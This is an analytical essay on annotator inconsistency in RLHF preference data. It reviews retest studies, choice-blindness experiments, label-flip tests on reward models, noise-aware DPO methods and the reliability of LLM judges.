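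But this standard still needs a justification. If the justification is that users prefer it, the standard rests on preferences again, this time preferences about standards. If it is that users live better under it, the standard depends on a theory of what makes a life go well, and people disagree about that at least as much as about takeaway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor a third justification, that people with different interests could agree to the standard. A delivery company and a user trying to save money may not agree on much, so a lot depends on who takes part and what happens if they can't reach agreement.

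The software's role does less than one might hope to settle which of a user's conflicting requests it should follow. A good waiter who was told "don't let me" would still bring the food, while a good boxing coach who was told the same thing might well refuse to give in. People know what to expect from waiters and coaches because both jobs have existed for a long time. No such tradition exists for software that remembers what its user said in January and can also spend the user's money.

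A negotiated standard doesn't avoid the problem of constructed answers either. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their criticism to the written principles that some developers use in training, because those also rest on human judgment. Defenders of negotiated standards can fairly reply that people can discuss one principle for months, hear objections and revise it, which nobody does for each of 100,000 comparisons. The resulting principle is still constructed, but with care, much like what Slovic's architects were supposed to produce. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for it.

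### What unstable answers can still tell a developer

A developer might also reply that preferences don't have to be settled to be useful. If a user orders noodles on 75% of late evenings and curry on the rest, an app that lists noodles first will usually match the order, even if the user decides afresh each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, agreeing that an annotator who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A and that training on it can be defensible.

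However, the same 75% can mean much less. Suppose A is on the left three times out of four, and an annotator always picks the answer on the left. The annotator picks A 75% of the time, but the developer learns nothing about A from those choices. If the developer randomizes the order, the figure falls to 50%, which correctly indicates no preference between the answers.

Randomizing works here because left and right are plainly irrelevant. It works less well when both ways of asking are reasonable. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, the safe bet came out ahead in 51% of choices but only about 12% of price comparisons. A developer who pooled equal numbers of each would find it ahead 31% of the time, and one who collected more choices than price comparisons would get a higher figure. The average depends on the mix of questions, and nothing about the students determines the correct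 mix.

Another reply is that many preferences are stable and only look unstable because each survey question measures them badly. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged many survey questions on the same broad issue and found well-structured, stable opinions. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which uses surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, also reports surprisingly stable policy preferences among both more and less politically sophisticated people.

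Freeder, Lenz and Turney point out in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (2019) that averaging someone's answers reduces random variation whether it comes from the question or from the person, so a stable average doesn't show that the question was at fault. They looked at 475 Americans who answered four questions about economic policy in 1972 and again in 1976. The correlation between people's average positions in the two years was 0.88 among those who correctly placed the presidential candidates relative to each other on all four issues both times, and 0.36 among those who did so on none. Across several surveys, they estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They don't claim to know whether knowing the parties' positions makes opinions stable or whether people with firm opinions learn where the parties stand.

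This dispute is about politics, which many people rarely think about. Annotators often have an easier job, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that stable preferences probably support many judgments where one answer is clearly better. Lichtenstein and Slovic also designed their bets to produce reversals, with two options of nearly equal average value, so a student who reversed gave up little. They suggest that people's shortcuts may work well in a world that isn't designed to exploit those shortcuts. That defense is weaker for someone using a delivery app, because its designers can test which photograph, discount and time of night sell the most food.

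## How often annotators contradict themselves

The most direct way to check whether an annotator has a settled preference is to show them the same two answers again later, with their first choice hidden. Their self-agreement rate is the share of items they judge the same way both times. Most preference datasets can't be used to calculate this rate, because the same annotator rarely sees an item twice.

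Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which the same person had rated similar prompts, because the more widely used ones lack repeated items. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported self-agreement. More than half of those dealt with machine translation. Where the interval between ratings was clear, most of the 56 had repeated the items within a single session, when annotators could still remember their answers.

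Developers usually check whether different annotators agree, but when two disagree, this check can't show whether they hold different views or whether one of them would have answered differently the next day. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who run annotation projects, reports that very few of them measure self-agreement. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) gives time and money as the main drawbacks of retesting annotators. It adds that a longer job can make annotators tired and careless, which would lower the consistency that the retest is meant to measure.

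Measuring how often annotators contradict themselves needn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. If annotators agreed with themselves about 75% of the time, 500 repeats would be enough to estimate the overall rate to within roughly 4 percentage points.

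### The same two answers, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest that closely resembles the comparisons in RLHF. In the main study, participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. They rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

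Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer as before 68.0% of the time. The last column of the table shows the reliability of a single judgment, calculated from each rate using a formula explained below.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Implied reliability of one judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% |
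| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% |

The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences because the slight ones were so unstable. That was a reasonable precaution, but the sample is very small. If the 75 judgments were independent, the true overall rate could plausibly lie between 57% and 77%. They came from only ten people, so the uncertainty is larger than that. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be chance.

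The design also affects the rate. All 75 pairs started with a preference for one answer, so a participant who moved to "about the same" counts as having changed, although that is a milder change than switching sides. The researchers used a language model to pick pairs with substantial differences, and ordinary pairs, whose answers are often more alike, might produce lower agreement. Participants also judged answers to their own questions, and an annotator judging answers to a stranger's question has less idea what would be useful.

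### What 68% agreement says about a single judgment

A self-agreement rate of 68% doesn't mean that 32% of the judgments were wrong. Suppose a person has a usual view about each pair, and each judgment matches that view with probability p. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, two judgments agree when both match the usual view or both depart from it:

agreement = p² + (1 - p)²

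With p = 0.8, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. So each judgment matches the person's usual view 80% of the time, and one in five departs from it. To go from agreement to reliability, we can solve for p:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement - 1)) / 2

The formula allows only two answers, so it ignores "about the same". It also assumes that nobody really changed their mind in the three days. Its most important assumption is that errors are equally likely on every pair. Without it, a very different account fits the same result. Suppose people have a firm view on 36% of pairs and in effect toss a coin on the other 64%, as Converse thought many survey respondents did. They would give the same answer again on all of the firm pairs and half of the others, which also gives 68%.

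If every judgment is 80% reliable, every label carries some information about what the annotator likes. But if nearly two-thirds of the judgments are random, those labels carry none, and a developer would benefit from finding and removing them.

Telling the accounts apart would take at least four judgments of each pair, because both predict that three judgments will all match 52% of the time. With four judgments, the first account predicts a two-two split on about 15% of pairs, and the coin-toss account predicts 24%. In a sample of 75 pairs, that is roughly 12 splits against 18, so a developer would need a much larger retest to be confident of the difference.

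### Different scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues had far more data, but it is harder to interpret. In their PRISM dataset, people scored chatbot replies out of 100, and in PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

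The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, which seems hard to reconcile with 19.9% overall. The two figures probably describe different sets of pairs. A check in the appendix, at the same similarity threshold, finds 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs inconsistent, which is close to the median. The median could also be higher than the overall rate if a few very consistent people supplied most of the pairs.

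The average difference between scores, 23.7 points, also fits the larger set better. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by more than 60 points on average to produce that overall average. The inconsistent pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues examined closely differed by an average of 35 points.

The method matches prompts, and the replies may differ, so neither PRISM figure is a self-agreement rate. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies, and only 44 of those 65 had both replies from the same model. Someone who scores a good answer 80 and a poor answer to the same question 40 hasn't contradicted themselves. The larger set probably contains many such pairs.

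The 44 remaining cases are real contradictions, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. An accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache got 89 and 15 from the same person.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into their four categories: 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine preference that wasn't fully formed. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classed as non-attitudes, partly because the content helped to decide the category. The person who scored "Hello" three ways may also have been comparing each reply with whatever they had just read.

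Ghafouri and colleagues chose these 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so sorting them can't show how common inconsistency is. The annotators' self-agreement rate would be about 90% if they had also scored 400 other repeated exchanges consistently, but 50% if they had scored only 44 others consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't estimate how common non-attitudes or constructed preferences are among consistent answers.

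The PluriHarms figure is based on 673 comparisons, but these come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of the pairs, one prompt is worse than the other, for example because it asks for more graphic detail, so a 15-point gap between their ratings may be right. The other three pairs ask for the same thing in different words, which makes them a better test of whether annotators contradict themselves. On these, 70.8% of annotators' paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

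How often annotators contradicted themselves depended heavily on the subject. Only 5% gave ratings more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied. For two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24.2% did, including one person who rated one request 100 and the other 0. The average rating also fell from 79.6 to 64.7 between the two wordings, so the change in wording tended to lower ratings. These results show how sensitive people are to wording, but not how much their views vary over time.

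Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of people are more inconsistent than others. For each annotator, they compared how much ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences between annotators, and the inconsistent annotators did not form a separate cluster. Screening people by background would therefore do little to reduce inconsistency.

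This measure compares an annotator's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. An annotator who distinguishes mild from severe prompts about self-harm will therefore look less consistent than one who rates them all 100. This may partly explain why the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

### When someone swaps the choice

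An annotator can also fail to recognize their own choice a moment after making it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested annotators for this effect, known as choice blindness. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. For four of each person's pairs, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice.

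Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant had picked an answer that explained how Lucifer became associated with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% depends on a strict definition of detection. To count as detecting a swap, participants had to write that the answer on the screen wasn't the one they had chosen, and a complaint about its quality didn't count. Some wrote reasons that matched their original choice although the page showed the other answer, which suggests they remembered something about that choice. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards although they hadn't objected to any swap. People doing paid work online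 may not bother to report what looks like a glitch.

Even so, the experiment shows that an annotator's written explanation is poor evidence of why they chose an answer. Developers who ask for explanations as a quality check may be collecting reasons that annotators made up when asked.

The experiment doesn't measure whether preferences are stable, because nobody judged the same pair twice. An annotator might pick the same answer every time and still not recognize that answer a second later, when the page shows it alone and without its original label, while another might notice every swap but choose differently next week. Wu treats the result as evidence that people construct their preferences when asked, but it is also consistent with stable preferences and a poor memory for text.

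The two answers in each pair may also have been close in quality, which would give participants less reason to care about their choice or remember it. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time. That figure compares different people, but it suggests that neither answer was clearly better.

Wu cites earlier choice blindness experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped photograph of a face as their own choice later made choices that fitted it. Reminding annotators of their first answer could therefore create some of the agreement that a retest is supposed to measure.

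### Stress and working conditions

The retest arithmetic assumes that departures from a person's usual view are random and independent of each other. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that some departures come from the annotator's state while working, such as stress after hours of reading distressing material. They modify the usual reward-model formula so that an answer's reward depends on this state.

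The dataset then records an average over whatever states the annotators were in. Random bad days mostly cancel out, but working conditions don't if they shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction.

Suppose rested annotators choose a very warm reply over a plain one 50% of the time and stressed annotators choose it 70% of the time. If stressed annotators produce 10% of the labels, the warm reply wins 52% of comparisons. If they produce 80% of the labels, perhaps because the whole team moderates violent content in the morning, it wins 66%.

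Shared conditions can also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If the errors in any two labels have a correlation of r, a standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent labels that n labels are worth:

n / (1 + (n - 1)r)

With 1,000 labels and a correlation of only 0.01, the answer is about 91.

This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions and an audit plan, but no measurements of annotators. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and little comes from people who compare chatbot answers. Preference datasets often include timestamps but usually leave out breaks, workload and earlier tasks.

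A developer could test the idea more directly by giving annotators the same pairs at the start and end of a shift. An ordinary retest may miss the effect, because an annotator who works every evening after another job will be just as tired three days later.

### Which judgments are stable

Retests of other kinds of annotation offer a comparison for preferences between chatbot answers. At one extreme, *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports how consistently one expert analyzed the grammar of stock phrases in medieval Latin documents. The phrases recurred weeks or months apart, and the expert had no record of the earlier decisions. The paper calls these figures an upper bound, since exact repeats are the easiest case.

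Abercrombie and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 50 short texts for each of four tasks, then repeat the labeling two weeks later. They picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the crowdworkers probably agreed with themselves less often than they would have on typical texts. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Each rated three of the pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the two answers in reverse order.

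| Task | People | Gap | Same judgment again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar of recurring Latin phrases | 1 | Weeks or months | 99.3% to 100% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 16 | Two weeks | 80.5% |
| Is this text offensive? | 16 | Two weeks | 74.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 16 | Two weeks | 72.6% |
| Is this text positive, negative or objective? | 16 | Two weeks | 69.2% |
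| Which chatbot answer is better? | 10 | Three days | 68.0% |
| How similar are these answers overall? | 8 | At least 12 items | 67% (16 of 24) |

The order in the middle of the table means little. The questions about reference and offensiveness had two possible labels and the other two had three, so people were more likely to repeat a label by chance on the first two. A rough correction that assumes people use all the labels equally often moves offensiveness from second place among the four to last. Abercrombie and colleagues found no clear difference between social judgments, such as offensiveness, and linguistic ones, such as whether one sentence follows from another, though they had expected one.

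The crowdworkers were all inconsistent to a similar degree. The most consistent person repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent 67.5%, so a few careless people can't account for the result. But only 16 of the original 30 finished both rounds, and those who dropped out may have been more or less consistent.

The similarity ratings look steadier if one-point differences count as agreement. Qiu and colleagues found that no repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. Annotators repeated their exact rating in 18 of 24 cases when they judged only the form of the answers, and in 19 of 24 when they judged only the meaning. Yet different annotators agreed much less about meaning than about form. People can evidently disagree with each other while each holds a fairly steady view, although 24 repeats are too few to conclude more.

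Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which annotators agreed with themselves less as the time between judgments grew. The gaps ranged from minutes to days in one study and from a week to a month in the other. Repeating an item within a session is therefore likely to overstate how stable a judgment is over several weeks.

Annotators can be fairly consistent when sorting texts into familiar categories. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person labeled news articles by topic twice, and the two sets of labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

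Labels that require more interpretation can be much less stable. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times for each myth, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. Agreement on where the segments began was moderate to good, at 0.47 to 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, another scale that corrects for chance. Agreement on the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity with them doesn't explain the low agreement. The result comes from a single reader, but it compares two kinds of judgment about the same texts at the same times.

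Annotators are most consistent when the text largely settles the answer, as with the grammar of a stock phrase, but they sometimes contradict themselves even then. In PRISM, a chatbot failed obviously by repeating the user's sentence, and the same annotator scored this failure at 1 and at 47. Judgments that require annotators to interpret a text or weigh one quality against another are less stable, and weak preferences between two competent answers may be among the least stable.

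Annotators probably reverse about a quarter to a third of their difficult judgments within days or weeks, which is close to the 25% that Sugden reports for repeated choices. The rate should be lower when one answer is clearly wrong, but developers mostly need human judgment for pairs where neither answer is clearly wrong.

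## What contradictory labels do to a reward model

An annotator who would choose differently next week still gives a single label today, and the reward model trains on it like any other. Random reversals mostly weaken what the model learns, but reversals that tend to go in one direction can change which answer gets the higher reward.

### Random flips shrink the reward gap

Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability p, and accidents such as misclicks reverse a share e of all labels. A label favors A if the annotator preferred A and no accident happened, or if the annotator preferred B and one did:

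observed rate = (1 - e)p + e(1 - p) = (1 - 2e)p + e

Suppose a person prefers A to B 80% of the time, but accidents flip 20% of the labels. A then wins 68% of the labeled comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A still gets the higher reward, because flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies A's lead over an even split by 1 - 2e, which stays above zero until e reaches 50%.

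A flip rate of 20% is realistic, since the three-day retest of chatbot answers implied about that much error per judgment. At that rate, preferences of different strengths shrink as follows:

| True preference for A | True reward gap | Labels favoring A | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

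Flipped labels shrink the reward gap most for strong preferences. With 20% flips, no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so no gap can exceed 1.39 however much better the answer is. The gap for the 60% preference shrinks to 59% of its original size, while the gap for the 99% preference shrinks to 29%. When developers train the language model against the reward, they therefore can't make up for both losses with a single change to the penalty on moving away from the starting model. Lowering that penalty would work if every gap shrank by the same proportion.

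Developers also need more labels to detect a preference when some labels are flipped. If the preference is slight, they need about 1/(1 - 2e)² times as many, where e is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 6.3 times as many at 30%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. Performance followed the same overall trend as with clean labels, but the underlying theory predicts that trend only with a larger number of comparisons.

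### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu tested how flipped labels affect real reward models, using HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with about 160,000 training comparisons. Wu flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels at random, then trained one model with 86 million parameters and another with 2 billion. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

Wu measured the reward margin, which is the average reward of the answers people chose minus that of the answers they rejected. On a fitted curve, the margin halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped for the small model and 32.6% for the large one. The larger figure is less certain because Wu tested no flip rate between 30% and 50%. It is also higher than the arithmetic allows, since flipping 25% of labels should at least halve every reward gap. Something in the larger model's training must have kept its margin from shrinking as much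 as expected.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward, fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. These small drops fit the formula, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Individual rankings changed more. At 10% flips, the small model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, but it corrected almost as many pairs as it newly got wrong. Some of these differences would probably appear between any two training runs. The correlation between reward and length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% flips.

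In one test, Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, and most of the signal remained. Reversing the 30% with the smallest margins instead nearly eliminated the signal in both models. This is worrying because annotators are probably least consistent on close calls. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas annotators who toss a coin on close calls would reverse only about half. Their labels would give the reward model no information about those pairs, rather than wrong information.

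Wu tested how a damaged reward model affects the final answers by using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. The test used 200 prompts with up to 64 answers each, and the reward model trained on unflipped labels graded the picks. Using that same model to pick answers raised the grade by 0.335. Using a model trained with 50% of labels flipped raised it by about zero, because such labels contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as they chose from more answers, so a developer watching only those scores would think the answers were steadily improving.

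The damage can be easier to see in a trained language model. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. They compared models trained with some labels flipped against one trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% would mean the flips did no harm. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped.

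All these experiments used artificial flips. Wu flipped labels in a dataset where, by Wu's estimate, 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong.

### When the inconsistency leans one way

Real annotators may not err equally in both directions. Suppose 60% of them consider a prompt harmful. If 20% of all labels flip at random, 56% of the labels will still be "harmful". But if 20% of the "harmful" labels turn into "harmless" ones and none change the other way, the share falls to 48%, and the majority label will be wrong even if more labels are collected.

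In PluriHarms, 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts. The less consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average, so the data may be biased in this way. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The reported 18.6% is probably too high. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Removing the inconsistent annotators therefore seems to have changed 11.3% of the verdicts. The 18.6% looks like the two counts added together.

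Even 11% is a lot of verdicts, and removing these people could correct an error or silence a view, depending on why they gave lower ratings. Annotators who pick numbers carelessly would average near 50, so they would rate dangerous prompts too low and harmless ones too high. People with a permissive view would have no reason to rate harmless prompts higher than others do, so the existing ratings could help distinguish the two explanations. Some of the people removed may also have been careful readers, since the measure penalizes anyone who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones.

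*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the dataset, treats disagreement between annotators as information. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. These and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predict inconsistency. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore probably wouldn't remove one demographic group, but it could still remove a permissive opinion that people in every group hold.

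Some evidence suggests that filtering does this. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three ways of finding careless annotators from their labels on fairly subjective tasks. Most spammers' labels looked much like those of good annotators, and the filters sometimes removed people with minority opinions instead. Under most methods, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without catching spammers more accurately. The filters worked best when they removed very few people, whereas the PluriHarms comparison removes half. But at least some of these filters look for disagreement with other people, so the result may not fully apply to a filter based on self-contradiction.

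Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test the effect of removal on a trained model.

### Repeating, grading and discarding labels

Developers who collect their own labels can show annotators some pairs more than once. If each judgment is 80% reliable and errors are independent, the majority of three judgments is right about 90% of the time. But collecting three judgments per pair triples the labeling cost, and a reward model usually learns more from three new pairs than from one pair judged three times. Repeats are therefore more useful for measuring noise than for removing it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to estimate that person's consistency.

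Each way of handling a contradiction commits developers to one of the four positions. If they keep the last judgment, they follow the annotator's latest preference. If they take the majority, they assume the annotator has a steadier underlying preference. Showing the annotator both judgments is a way of asking what they prefer. If developers discard the pair, they treat the annotator as having no settled preference about it.

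Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer an answer. Using these ratings assumes that people can report the strength of a preference and that strong preferences are steadier, so the method fits the view that people have steady preferences to infer. The evidence that strong preferences are steadier is mixed. They stayed the same somewhat more often in the three-day retest, but Lichtenstein and Slovic's students felt about as sure of the choices they later contradicted as of their other choices.

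*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) suggests that strength labels don't need to be well calibrated. Without added noise, reward models trained on such labels had an accuracy of 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. With systematic shifts in the reported strength, accuracy was between 80.8% and 84.6%. Random noise did more damage, lowering accuracy to 80.4% when it affected 25% of the labels and to 75.7% at 50%. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on reasoning or difficult chat questions.

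*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 pairs in which a participant had preferred one answer. Its model predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices correctly, but this is weak evidence of how well it would predict the dropped ones.

The retest doesn't quite support dropping slight preferences, which assumes there is no settled preference behind them. It implied that slight judgments are 71% reliable and strong ones 85%. At those rates, flips make a slight label worth roughly a third of a strong one, so the 382 dropped pairs would have held about as much information as 140 strong ones. Giving them less weight would have kept some of it. But if most slight preferences are coin tosses, there was no information to keep, and the retest was too small to tell whether they are.

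### Training that allows for wrong labels

Developers who can't collect new labels can change the training formula, for example by giving each annotator a reliability weight w. If the reward model gives a label probability p, the formula replaces p with wp + (1 - w)(1 - p). An annotator's labels count fully when w is 1 and have no effect on the reward model when w is 0.5.

Giving each annotator a single reliability weight assumes that everyone is trying to report the same underlying preference. If nine annotators like detailed answers and one likes short ones, the tenth may end up with a weight below 0.5, and the model will count each of that person's votes for a short answer as evidence for the long one. The method also assumes that a person is equally reliable on every pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that noise depends on the item and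 is worse for complex or ambiguous prompts. Its estimates of noise in public preference datasets range from minor to nearly 50%.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore estimate a separate flip probability, e, for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, uses these estimates in the formula from the start of this section. A second, simpler model estimates e from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the language model currently scores them. At e = 0.5 training ignores the pair, and above 0.5 it pushes the language model towards the answer the annotator rejected.

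In one test on a small model with 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO. But Xu and colleagues generated the flips from features such as answer length, the kind of pattern FA-DPO is designed to detect. On the same dataset without added flips, FA-DPO improved accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its answers beat the starting model's no more often than DPO's did (66.9% vs. 67.0%).

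FA-DPO takes a strong form of the third position, that there is a steadier preference to infer. Xu and colleagues assume that the annotator has a true intention and that something external, such as a distraction, corrupts the label. The labels can't confirm this. If A beats B in 68% of comparisons, annotators could truly prefer A 80% of the time with 20% of labels flipped, or 68% of the time with none flipped. They could even prefer A only 20% of the time, and so usually prefer B, with 80% of labels flipped. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and developers can solve it only by assuming something about when people make mistakes.

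Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, relies on most labels being right. It starts with ordinary DPO training, then compares each label with the resulting model's ranking of the two responses. Labels that match the ranking or conflict with it only mildly keep full weight. Beyond that, the stronger the conflict, the less weight the label gets. At flip rates from 10% to 30%, models trained this way won 53% to 55% of comparisons with the model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. They also won 52.8% when Luo and colleagues added no flips, so the advantage doesn't come only from countering the artificial flips.

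The method found only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct. Better engineering can't fully solve this. Luo and colleagues prove a limit for a developer who has one label per pair, knows the true reward gap d, and thinks a flip as likely as not. The developer will wrongly classify the label at least this often:

1/(1 + exp(|d|))

The error rate is 5% for a gap of 3 but 27% for a gap of 1, and it approaches 50% as the gap approaches zero. So the flips that did the most harm in Wu's experiment are the hardest to find. The method also can't distinguish a sincere minority opinion from a flip, because the model has mostly learned from the majority.

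### Replacing the annotator with a language model

Developers can instead ask a language model to compare the answers, but these "LLM judges" contradict themselves too. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three judges, running each three times with identical instructions. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of conversations from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark where the judge picks one of two models or a tie. Two of its runs therefore agreed at most 74% of the time on average, which is not clearly more often than people agreed with themselves in the retests.

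Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, and made the test hard by choosing answers of similar quality. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict, and for 28% of questions more than 20% did. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. The judges in both studies are now old, and newer models may be more consistent.

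Haldar and Hockenmaier found that turning off the randomness in a judge's output didn't improve its accuracy. When Qwen3-32B checked summaries for factual errors, it was 79.4% accurate in a typical run, 79.2% with randomness off and 80.6% with a majority vote over three runs. A judge can also be consistently wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a judge that repeated its exact score 97.3% of the time agreed less well with human ratings than one that did so 92.3% of the time.

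LLM judges are also easy to sway. Wu told judges that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median judge switched 91.4% of the time.

A developer who takes the majority of 11 runs is again inferring a steady preference, but it is now the model's preference and may not match any person's. A judge that applies a written standard fits better with the view that people often have no settled preference, and with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to train assistants towards agreed standards. The wording of the standard then matters a lot. When Yagubyan reworded the judges' instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

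## Can assistants tell a changed mind from a passing wish?

A reward model pools judgments from many people, so one annotator's change of mind barely affects it, but an assistant with memory may serve the same user for months, so every change of mind matters. Suppose a user made a rule in January to limit takeaway, then orders noodles three Tuesdays in a row. They may have given up the rule, or they may be having a hard month. The assistant's best guess should depend partly on how often people's preferences really change.

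### How much everyday preferences move

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026; first released in April, revised in November) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. About every two weeks, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as how much they liked spicy food or crowds, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey, they said whether they had done it and rated the six preferences again.

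Of the 470 events that had happened or were underway and had complete ratings, 17.5% came with a large change, meaning that two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. That is as far as from neutral to the top of the scale. With a lower threshold, change looks much more common:

| Minimum move | Events in which two to five ratings moved that far | Average number of ratings that moved |
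|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.9 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.0 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.6 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.6 |

These figures exclude events after which only one rating or all six changed, because Li and colleagues wanted a number for a simulation that changes two to five preferences at a time.

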